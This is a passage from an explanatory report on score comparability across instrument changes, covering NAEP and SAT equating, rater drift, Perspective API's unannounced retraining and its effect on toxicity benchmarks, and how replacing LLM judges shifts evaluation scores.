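NAEP had better evidence when it moved its mathematics and reading tests to digital devices in 2017, because it randomly assigned students to paper or digital versions, mostly within the same school. Students scored lower on the digital version, and the gap was larger in fourth grade than in eighth. NAEP made a single nationwide adjustment to the average and spread of the digital scores. After that, scores on the two versions agreed within sampling error for nearly every state and major student group. A single correction had caused a dispute in PISA, but NAEP's samples were large enough to check its correction state by state.

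Errors accumulate over a long series of equated tests, as they do over a series of bridge studies. Moses cites a study that found evidence that the verbal and mathematics scales of the SAT, the US college admissions test, had both drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, each new version of the SAT was linked to four older ones, so that one bad link would do less damage and be easier to notice.

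### Graders who become stricter

Scores on essays and other written answers can drift even when the questions stay the same, because graders may become stricter or more lenient. This is called rater drift. The standard remedy is to have current graders re-mark some saved answers. An evaluator can check a judge model the same way, by having it rescore stored essays.

Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that the difference between the two sets of average marks determines the correction. If the current graders mark the old essays 0.3 lower on average, the testers can add 0.3 to the new essays' marks. This makes the marks comparable but not necessarily more accurate. If the current graders are right to be stricter, the correction brings back the old leniency.

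The choice of which old answers to rescore can make scoring appear to drift when it hasn't. Donoghue and Sgammato of ETS study this problem in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025). Testers often select equal numbers of answers at each mark to get enough examples of rare marks, then compare the old and new averages as if they had drawn the answers at random.

To see why this fails, suppose 20% of essays deserve to pass and every grader judges each essay correctly 90% of the time. The original graders then pass 26% of the essays, including some weak ones by mistake. The testers pick 50 essays that passed and 50 that failed. On average, the new graders will pass about 33 of the first 50 and 6 of the rest, for a total of 39. They appear much stricter than the original graders, who passed 50, but the standards haven't changed. The total falls because many of the essays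 that originally passed were weak, and the new graders correctly fail most of those.

A sample of 26 passes and 74 fails, which matches the original proportions, would avoid the problem. About 17 of the passes and 9 of the fails would pass this time, giving 26 passes as before. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution works for any sample, provided a second grader marked some of the essays in the original year. In this example, that second grader would also have passed about 65% of the essays the first grader passed and 12% of those the first grader failed. If the new graders' rates match these, there is no sign of drift.

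In a simulation with 78,750 combinations of conditions, the usual comparison produced far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each mark. The corrected methods had average false alarm rates of about 2% or less, and the best one detected real changes 79% of the time on average. When testers find serious drift in a question, they can drop it from the new test or treat the old and new versions as two different questions, which removes it from the anchor set.

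Rater drift does not always matter much. According to a summary by Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, a 2019 study by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge found that essay graders in one large testing programme became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Opposite changes may partly cancel out in a total score, so this result is less reassuring to anyone who uses the marks for a single trait.

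### When software does the grading

Many testing programmes now mark essays with software, and they sometimes replace one scoring engine with another. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise as with human graders, even if the new engine is an improved version of the old one. A programme that still has both engines can run them on the same stored essays, which gives the precision of the same-people design without its main weakness.

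Programmes commonly accept an essay-scoring engine if it agrees with human graders at least as often as the graders agree with each other. This test can miss a change in scoring when one engine replaces another. Suppose the old and new engines each give the same mark as a human on 80% of essays. The old engine's errors are evenly split between one mark too high and one mark too low, while the new engine's are all one mark too high. The agreement rate stays the same, but the average mark rises by 0.2 when the new engine takes over.

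Bennett and colleagues regard agreement with humans as only one piece of evidence. They would also check how an engine handles unusual answers, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether its marks predict performance on other tasks. They add that the results apply to marks for particular questions and students and may not hold for others. None of their checks specifically tests whether a new version gives the same marks as the old one, which requires a direct comparison.

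That comparison has to cover more than the average. Boyer, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, simulated scoring with different amounts of bias and variability. Changing either made total scores less comparable, especially near the top and bottom of the scale. A correction based on the average could therefore suit most students but be wrong for the strongest and weakest, who may be close to a cut-off for a prize or a pass.

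ETS has also considered using software to detect drift in human graders. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated whether ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, could help keep the scale stable on the writing test of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. If human marks moved away from the engine's marks over the years, the graders might have drifted, or students might have begun to write in ways that people and software score differently. If ETS updated the engine during the same period, it could no longer serve as a fixed reference.

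### What the professional standards require

The main US guidance on these questions is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly. According to Bennett and colleagues, the 2014 edition requires a clear rationale and supporting evidence for any claim that scores from different versions of a test are interchangeable. Testers who make a weaker claim must still give a rationale and direct evidence for the degree of comparability they claim.

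This puts the burden of proof on whoever compares the scores. A testing programme cannot assume a change was harmless just because nobody has shown that it did damage. Bennett and colleagues describe the requirement for versions of a test, but the same reasoning should apply to a new scoring engine. Moses includes scoring procedures among the conditions that must stay the same for equating.

The Standards do not specify which evidence is sufficient. Bennett and colleagues use other research to list what to check, including whether the versions have the same internal structure, whether each question is equally difficult in both, and whether the scores are equally precise and similarly distributed. They also recommend checking whether the scores relate to other measures in the same way and whether gaps between groups of students stay the same. Few programmes can collect all this evidence, so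 they still rely partly on professional judgement. The associations have been revising the Standards, and *Joint Standards Revision Survey* reports testing professionals' views of the process.

A programme can also stop claiming that its new scores are comparable to its old ones. When NAEP moved its writing test to computers in 2011, it gave students tools such as a spell checker and a thesaurus, and set tasks with a specific purpose and audience. NAEP started a new trend without studying how the new scores related to the old ones, because it considered an up-to-date test more important than comparability.

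Digital testing makes it harder to prove that scores are still comparable. When NAEP used paper, it changed its procedures only occasionally and could run a bridge study each time. Devices, operating systems and testing software now change continually. Bennett and colleagues doubt that NAEP could afford a study at every major change, or that such studies would be enough to keep its trends valid.

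### What the methods assume

Most of these methods need many respondents. In the earlier example, a question appeared to become easier by 0.29. With 1,000 students on each occasion and 20 anchor questions, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the change would be hard to explain by chance. With 100 students, the standard error would be about 0.29, as large as the change.

Having many respondents also helps separate a change in a question from the quirks of the people answering it. If one student has seen a question before, the average score of a thousand students barely changes. A hosted model is one respondent, however many times an evaluator asks it the same question. More requests give a more precise estimate of how often that model answers correctly, but they cannot show whether the question has become easier in general or only for that model.

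The common-question method also assumes that the average difficulty of the anchor questions has stayed fixed, and the rescored-essay method assumes that the essays have not changed. Stored essays are safer because testers can verify that the text is the same, while a question's difficulty depends partly on what test takers have learned since the last test.

Finally, the old and new scores must measure the same quantity. If students may use a calculator on the new version of an arithmetic test, some questions no longer measure whether they can multiply. An analyst can still match the averages of the two versions, but the converted scores will not show how well a student multiplies without help.

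Testers can link scores from tests that measure somewhat different things, but they make a weaker claim about how comparable the scores are. A concordance table, such as the one for the SAT and ACT, pairs scores that have the same rank within a population. Moses cites a recommendation to publish such tables only for tests that correlate at 0.866 or more, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other. Even then, the table may be wrong for a group of students whose strengths differ from those of the population used to make it.

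## What happened when a standard toxicity scorer was retrained without notice?

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) resubmitted previously scored texts to Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. Many scores had changed, though some of the texts had been scored only months earlier. The changes altered the results of published comparisons between language models.

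### How Perspective became a standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to find the text toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes.

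Researchers soon adopted Perspective for their own work because it was free and spared people from reading large amounts of abuse. A 2026 survey covered 241 papers that had used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure social behaviour such as online hostility, and 29 to filter training text. The other 18 studied the tool itself.

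Much of Perspective's influence on AI evaluation came through RealToxicityPrompts, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020 to test how readily language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and its continuation. An evaluator has a language model write 25 new continuations of each prompt and scores them with Perspective. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. A simpler measure, the toxic fraction, is the share of continuations that score above 0.5. Evaluators also use Perspective's scores to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and they report results separately for each group.

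HELM, a Stanford benchmark that keeps adding new models, included a shorter version of this test. It scored each model's continuations when it added the model and kept those scores, so two models in the same table could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

### The same texts, scored twice

Gehman's team had scored the prompts before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023:

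| | Published | Rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |

By these counts, the number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 46%. The text of both the preprint and the version published at the EMNLP conference gives 49%, but the counts in both support the lower figure. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way. The texts were identical, so the changes came from the scorer.

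The fall does not mean that Perspective became 46% more lenient about text in general. Gehman's team had picked equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale, although highly toxic sentences are presumably rare on ordinary web pages. So many sentences in the top quarter were probably there because the old scorer had overrated them, and a new scorer would not repeat all of those mistakes. The number of full sentences in the top quarter fell from 25,000 to 5,228, but some of that fall would have occurred even if the new scorer had been just as strict on average. Donoghue and Sgammato describe the same effect in re-marked essays.

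Scores also fell for text that nobody had selected in this way. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity after toxic prompts was 0.75 in the original results and 0.62 when the team rescored the same continuations. If a researcher had tested a new method for making GPT-3 less toxic in 2023 and compared the result with the published 0.75, the method would have appeared to reduce toxicity by 17% even if it did nothing.

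Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcing changes, but had told users that it could not notify them of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain differences this large. A new multilingual model that Jigsaw described in 2022 may account for some of the differences, but the scores had no version number that would let a user check.

### Changed ranks and changed comparisons

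In April 2023 the team rescored the continuations of all 37 models then in HELM. The toxic fraction after toxic prompts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. At least 11 models therefore changed rank even though their toxic fraction stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places with a toxic fraction of 10.1% both times.

The largest change was for another OpenAI model, text-curie-001, whose toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, moving it from 35th to 23rd least toxic. That a drop of less than two percentage points moved it twelve places suggests the ranking was already fragile. The top of the table was more stable, and models from Cohere, where the study's authors worked, stayed among the ten least toxic. HELM had been running for only about six months.

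Rescoring the continuations still leaves the prompts sorted by their old scores. In their appendix, Pozzobon and colleagues also re-sorted the prompts using new scores. For Aleph Alpha's Luminous-base model, rescoring the continuations alone left the toxic fractions unchanged, at 4.1% after toxic prompts and 1.1% after non-toxic ones. Re-sorting the prompts raised these figures to 5.5% and 1.2%. Both could rise because the prompts that moved from the toxic group to the non-toxic group were probably milder than the other toxic prompts but harsher than most of the non-toxic ones, so moving them raised the average of both groups.

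Even two results from the same version of Perspective may not be comparable. HELM used five continuations per prompt instead of the 25 used in RealToxicityPrompts, and using fewer tends to lower the maximum toxicity score. HELM also took the score of the first passage that Perspective singled out, while RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole text.

Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. The paper on UDDIA, a method for doing this, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Rescoring lowered the figure to 23.6% only a couple of months after a conference had accepted the paper. The paper had also taken the scores for competing methods from a 2021 paper, so its comparison mixed scores from different dates.

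When the team rescored all six methods together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others on this measure. On a scale where 0 is the least toxic method and 1 is the most toxic, UDDIA rose by 0.11 and another method, DAPT, fell by 0.15. The other four barely moved. UDDIA's relative position hardly changed on two other measures of toxicity, so the rescoring weakened one of its published advantages but did not overturn the whole comparison.

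The choice of scorer can also affect conclusions about society. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) analysed about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. With GPT-4.1 as the classifier, the odds of severe incivility rose by 15% for each standard deviation of time. They found no trend when they checked with Perspective, which they attribute to its retraining and limited coverage. Their main findings held when they replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model calibrated on human-labelled tweets, which makes it more likely that the rise is real.

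### Was the new scorer better?

Some of the largest changes were plainly improvements. The old scorer gave 0.87 to "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club", and the new one gave it 0.01. The score for a prompt about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a prompt containing the phrase "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These extreme cases are weak evidence about the other prompts that changed. Many of the prompts that stopped counting as toxic contained the words "black", "white" or "sex". The new scorer may have become less biased, or it may have begun to miss real abuse. People would have to judge the prompts to find out which.

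Jigsaw's own comparison of two numbered versions of its toxicity model provides better evidence. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared the first and sixth versions on the same 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. It measured how often a harmless sentence containing a word such as "gay" scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. A perfect scorer would get 1, and one that guessed at random would get about 0.5.

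| Word | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first version did worse than guessing on text containing the word "homosexual". Its training data had too few harmless comments with such words, so it had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Jigsaw added more harmless examples. The improvement was much smaller on real comments and appeared mainly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added most of the new data. Results for comments about Black or Asian people did not improve. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) also gives reason for caution, as an outside audit found that Perspective's scores for sentences with identity terms still closely resembled those from 2017.

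Still, if the first version had been frozen, the studies that used it would have been comparable with each other, but all of them would have overstated the toxicity of ordinary sentences about gay people. Language also changes, so a frozen scorer will gradually miss more of the insults people use.

### Keeping the improvement and the comparison

NAEP handled this conflict by running two assessments, one that could change and one that stayed the same. A provider of a scoring model can do something similar with much less work, because it only has to keep the old version running and let users choose. Jigsaw offered more than one version publicly in 2019, when Borkan and colleagues compared them. By 2023, users could no longer request an earlier version.

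A version number would have been a useful start. ORES is a service that estimates whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging, and Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES* (2016) gave its users advance notice of retrained models. In its example, the estimated probability of damage fell from 0.29 to 0.18, and the version number in the response changed from 0.1.1 to 0.1.2. A researcher who saved the whole response could see why the score had changed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which compares Perspective's first and fifth versions, recommends that developers publish updated test results with each release.

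A version number shows that the scorer has changed, but not how the change affects scores. Measuring the effect requires keeping the old and new versions available together long enough for a bridge study, in which both score the same texts. The overlap would also let researchers finish current projects with the old version and use the better one for new projects.

The overlap would rarely produce a simple conversion formula. The average prompt score fell by 0.10, but subtracting 0.10 from every old score would be badly wrong for both the Indonesian football club and the swear words. Rescoring the texts is safer, but it is possible only if researchers have kept them. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release their models' outputs along with the scores and the date of scoring. They advise treating published scores as out of date if the outputs are unavailable.

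For HELM, they recommend a control set of fixed texts that the benchmark sends to Perspective whenever it adds a model. If the scores change, HELM should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove any it cannot rescore. Changes should be fairly easy to detect with Perspective, because recently added models got the same results when the team rescored them, which suggests little random noise. A language model used as a judge can be much noisier. The control set should still contain many kinds of text, since an update may affect only some of them.

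Some researchers have stopped using Perspective for this reason. *Whispering Experts* (2024) replaced it with a downloadable classifier because Perspective did not support pinning a version. Of the candidates, this classifier agreed best with Perspective, with a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both called about the same share of texts toxic, they would disagree on roughly one text in six. Researchers can reproduce the new scores, but they cannot simply add them to a table of old Perspective scores.

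Another hosted scorer can also be retrained without notice, and switching to one may not make new scores comparable with published ones. *Get more for less* (2024) found that some published RealToxicityPrompts scores had changed considerably by September 2023, and added OpenAI's moderation service as a second measure. On 10,000 texts, the moderation service's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original scorer's, which is too low for a concordance table to convert one into the other.

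### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

Rescoring with one version makes results comparable, but they can all share the same error. The survey of the 241 papers found that this risk was greater because Perspective was used at several stages of language model development. Researchers trained other classifiers using its scores as labels. Developers, including Google and DeepMind, used it to remove toxic text from training data, and evaluators then used it to grade the finished models.

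Several studies have found that Perspective gives harmless sentences in African-American English toxicity scores that are too high. A developer who removes everything above a threshold from the training data will therefore remove too many of these sentences, and the model will learn less about how speakers of the dialect write. If the model then avoids the dialect, Perspective may rate it as less toxic even though the filter has made it worse for some users. An independent scorer or human judges would be more likely to expose the error.

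### Closure and what might replace it

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen as AI has advanced and that its mission has changed. It will not directly help users move to another service. After the shutdown, nobody can repeat a Perspective evaluation on new text through the API.

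Before the closure, the survey team archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Anyone can run a new scorer on the same texts and compare the results, so a bridge study will remain possible after Perspective closes. However, the archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of those texts may disappear from the platforms that host them. Scoring also ran from 22 May to 28 August 2026, and without version numbers nobody can rule out an update during that time.

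The group also proposes ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Tie every result to a fixed version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and under what conditions |
| Contextuality | Consider who is speaking, whom they target and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Show how much people disagree about a text |
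| Multilinguality | Test and report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open source, free of any one company and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and labelling rules to outsiders |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous independent audits and publish what changed in response |
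| Sustainability | Have several funders, so that no single one can end it |

The first requirement matters most for keeping scores comparable. Independence and sustainability would help keep the scorer available, while most of the others concern whether its scores are right or fair. Meeting all the requirements together may be hard, because scoring in context requires personal information about speakers and their targets, and publishing details about the people who label texts creates further privacy risks. The group has not estimated the cost or tested the requirements on a working system.

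By its assessment, no available classifier offers both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but the model behind its alias, `omni-moderation-latest`, can change. Companies have previously handed over tools instead of closing them. In 2022, Meta transferred its Dynabench evaluation platform to MLCommons, a non-profit.

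The group has asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and labelling guidelines. If Jigsaw released the weights of even the final version, researchers could keep scoring new text with a fixed model. Jigsaw's closure notice does not mention such a release.

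## What happens to scores when a model used as judge is replaced?

Perspective's scores changed because Jigsaw retrained its classifier. When the judge is a general language model, scores can also change because of the software around it. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in quantized models, used Gemini as one of its judges through a command-line program that updated itself between two rounds of scoring. When the researchers rescored earlier answers, the rate based on Gemini's scores fell from 12.5% to 8.5% for one set and from 19.7% to 16.1% for another, and rose from 18.9% to 20.4% for a third. The likely cause was about 520 extra tokens that the updated program placed before their prompt. The researchers stopped the automatic updates and rescored samples of 150 earlier answers on the same day as the new ones, in effect a small bridge study.

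The scores were easy to repair because the answers had not changed. For the same reason, the methods for checking human graders fit judge models closely. The main difficulty is that a new judge may differ from the old one in more than strictness.

### How much a judge varies on its own

An evaluator has to know how much the old judge varies between runs before attributing a changed score to the new one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges compare ten models' answers with fixed reference answers at temperature zero, and ran every comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about 5% of individual verdicts, while two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13%.

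Most of this variation averaged out in the rankings. Two runs of Sonnet 4.5 ordered about two of the 45 pairs of models differently, while Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, ordered about five differently. Replacing the judge therefore changed the ranking more than rerunning it did, but not by much. The effect on scores was clearer. On MT-Bench, where the judge gives marks out of 10, the average was 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5 and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6.

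### Newer judges are not always stricter

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared more versions on a single set of essays. Twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on the 0–1000 scale of the country's school-leaving exam. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Replacement | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
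| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved marks in opposite directions, so the effect of one update would not have helped predict the effect of the next. All the models ran on Amazon's cloud service, and differences in how Amazon served them may explain part of the changes.

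Correlation with human marks is a common way to choose a judge, but it would not have revealed the largest of these changes. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, the average mark fell by 133 points, yet the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Correlation measures whether two graders tend to put essays in the same order, so taking 133 points off every essay would not change it.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed the uncertainty about serving by running open-weight models from fixed files. They set out to test the common belief that newer judges are harsher. Their judges scored research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which they also had the human reviewers' ratings. They used 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 without known defects and 12 with serious ones, and a wider pool to check whether the anchors gave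 the right picture. The table gives the average shifts in standard deviations of the scores:

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Turnover in top 30% of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Two of the three new judges were clearly more lenient, which is enough to refute the belief. The Gemma shift on the wider pool was too small to distinguish from zero.

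The average poorly describes what happened to Mistral, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It failed only at turning its assessment into a number. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones.

Because so many scores were tied, the 59% turnover in the top 30% partly reflects how the program broke ties. A random selection would replace 70% of the list on average. Rerunning the old Mistral on the same pool also replaced 38% of its top 30%. A later comparison, on the 220 proposals that all the judges had scored, implies a turnover of about 34% for Mistral, 14 percentage points above the average for reruns of the same version. The excess was 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. After allowing for noise, Gemma's ranking changed the most, although its average score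 hardly changed.

Zhang and Yang also checked whether the new versions scored differently because they knew more about the subject. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The lists covered few of the defects that human reviewers had found, so better evidence might bring the versions closer together.

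### When accuracy stays the same

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured judges' accuracy as how often they agreed with people about which of two answers was better. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax models. Of 18 tests between adjacent sizes or consecutive releases, only two showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up, which raised accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax update changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

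Swapping one MiniMax release for another could affect an evaluator's results even if the study's significance test shows no significant difference between them. The test compares the number of verdicts that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. If an update corrected 40 verdicts and made 40 others wrong, the test would show no significant difference, although 80 verdicts had changed. If the 40 corrections helped one tested model and the 40 new errors hurt another, the two could swap places in a ranking.

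A score may change after a judge is replaced because the new judge is more capable, because it has different biases, or because the evaluator's program reads its replies differently. Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". In one of their experiments, the program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A, so a new judge could change the result just by formatting its replies differently. The team had not saved the raw replies, so it couldn't tell how often the program had done this.

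Asking the same judge several times does little to improve its accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and only 48.2% with a majority of five, because it tended to make the same mistakes each time.

### Three ways to change an instrument

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure when a new judge replaces an old one. The scale's origin can move, the order of the items can change, or the scores can lose resolution. This invented example shows how five proposals might fare in each case:

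| Proposal | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

If the origin of the scale has moved, every proposal's score rises by one point. Suppose a research group funds everything that scores at least 6. It would fund D and E based on the old judge's scores, but B, C, D and E based on the new judge's. The group can correct for this by converting the scores, here by adding 1 to each old score or raising the threshold to 7.

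If the order has changed, the group would now fund C and E instead of D and E. The average may still be 5.6, so an evaluator who checks only the average will see nothing wrong. The remedy is to rescore all the old proposals with the new judge or to keep using the old one.

If the scores have lost resolution, the new judge cannot help the group choose. The remedy is to avoid using it for this task, or at least to use a different prompt. With Zhang and Yang's original instructions, the new Mistral gave its most common score to about 90% of the anchors. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, that share fell to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. The rewording hardly changed the old version's scores.

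### Why one conversion is not enough

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal $x$ as

$$s(x)=g\big(w\cdot z(x)+b\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and $w$ gives the weight of each. The offset $b$ raises or lowers the total, and the function $g$ converts the total into the reported score. Changing $b$ moves the origin, changing the relative weights in $w$ changes the order, and making $g$ nearly flat removes the resolution.

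Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally. Proposal B gets 3 for soundness and 7 for novelty, and C gets 7 and 3, so both score 5. The new judge gives soundness three quarters of the weight, so B now scores 4 and C scores 6, as in the table. No formula can convert the old scores to the new ones, because it would have to turn 5 into both 4 and 6. Any formula that keeps higher scores above lower ones would also leave D above C, although the new judge ranks C above D.

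For the third failure, replacing every old score with 7 predicts the new scores perfectly, but this conversion is useless. Zhang and Yang's conversions predicted Mistral's new scores far more accurately than Qwen's or Gemma's, which is why a small prediction error doesn't show that a conversion is useful.

The Gemma results show that conversion can work badly with real scores. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. This reversal rules out adding the same number to every score. Zhang and Yang also take it as proof that no single conversion could work, but a formula that stretched the scale could lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones. Better evidence for their claim is that the best straight-line conversion, fitted to the whole pool, removed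 less than 8% of the variation in the differences between old and new scores. A line fitted to 40 anchors increased the average prediction error from 1.01 to 1.20 points.

The old Gemma's scores apparently contained too little information for a formula to recover. It separated sound anchors from flawed ones by 1 standard deviation, compared with 3.9 for the new version. The new Gemma also agreed with human reviewers more closely than any of the other five judges did. An evaluator who kept the old version for comparability would have a worse instrument, just as freezing Perspective would have preserved its early bias.

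Conversion worked better for Qwen. A formula fitted to 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. It still did little to correct the scores of individual proposals, but much of the variation in how those scores shifted was noise, which no conversion can predict. When Zhang and Yang ran both versions again, the differences between versions for individual proposals correlated only weakly with those from the first run (0.25, against 0.81 for Gemma). The Qwen results are therefore weaker evidence than the Gemma results that the order of the proposals really changed.

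In Sunkavalli's essay data, converting a judge's marks to a human scale has a similar limit. On average, calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the spurious 133-point fall, but the typical error on individual essays across the judges fell only from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper judges originally failed 56% of all essays wrongly, going by the human marks. Calibration reduced that to 10%, but the judge now wrongly passed another 16%.

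### Checking a new judge on anchors

An evaluator can find out which failure has occurred before using a new judge. Zhang and Yang propose having the old and new versions score a few dozen anchors several times, which takes about 200 requests, and then checking for the three failures in this order:

| Failure | Sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items score nearly alike | Do not use the new judge |
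| Changed order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's own reruns do | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Moved origin | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Convert the scores |

The order matters because the average can shift in all three cases. An evaluator who started with the average might try to convert Mistral's scores instead of rejecting the new version.

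They settled the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so they tested the procedure on two new pairs of hosted models. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one. All four models still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and the procedure recommended converting the scores for both pairs. On the wider pool, GPT-5.5 reversed 33% of GPT-5.4's decisions, and converting the scores reduced this to 19%.

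That recommendation leaves out the second check, which tests whether the order of the rankings has changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, reruns of the same GPT version agreed at 0.89 for one version and 0.92 for the other, while the two versions agreed with each other at 0.85. By the published rule, the order had changed and the evaluator should have rescored everything. For this trial, however, Zhang and Yang had set thresholds only for the other two failures. The check also found a changed order in all three open-weight pairs. An evaluator who follows the rule strictly will therefore rescore after most replacements, which is the safer choice if the old texts are still available and the cost is acceptable.

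The number of anchor essays needed depends on the size of the shift to be detected. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five replacements at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 50 points across essays, its average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to tell from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points and the shift is clear.

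The evaluator should collect the old judge's anchor scores early, because access to a model can end during a study. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from Google's platform partway through the study. An evaluator who loses access may have to switch to another company's model. Among Zhang and Yang's judges, switching to one from a different model family changed 40% to 77% of the top 30%.

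### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies also use judges to monitor their own products. A judge scores a sample of a chatbot's answers every day, and staff investigate when the average score falls. Either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) introduces a method that uses anchors to determine which one changed.

Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored. Li's main experiments used 200. The judge scores them too, and the company records the average gap between its scores and the human ones. During monitoring, the program sends the current judge a randomly chosen anchor after every five new answers. Since the anchors are fixed, a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.

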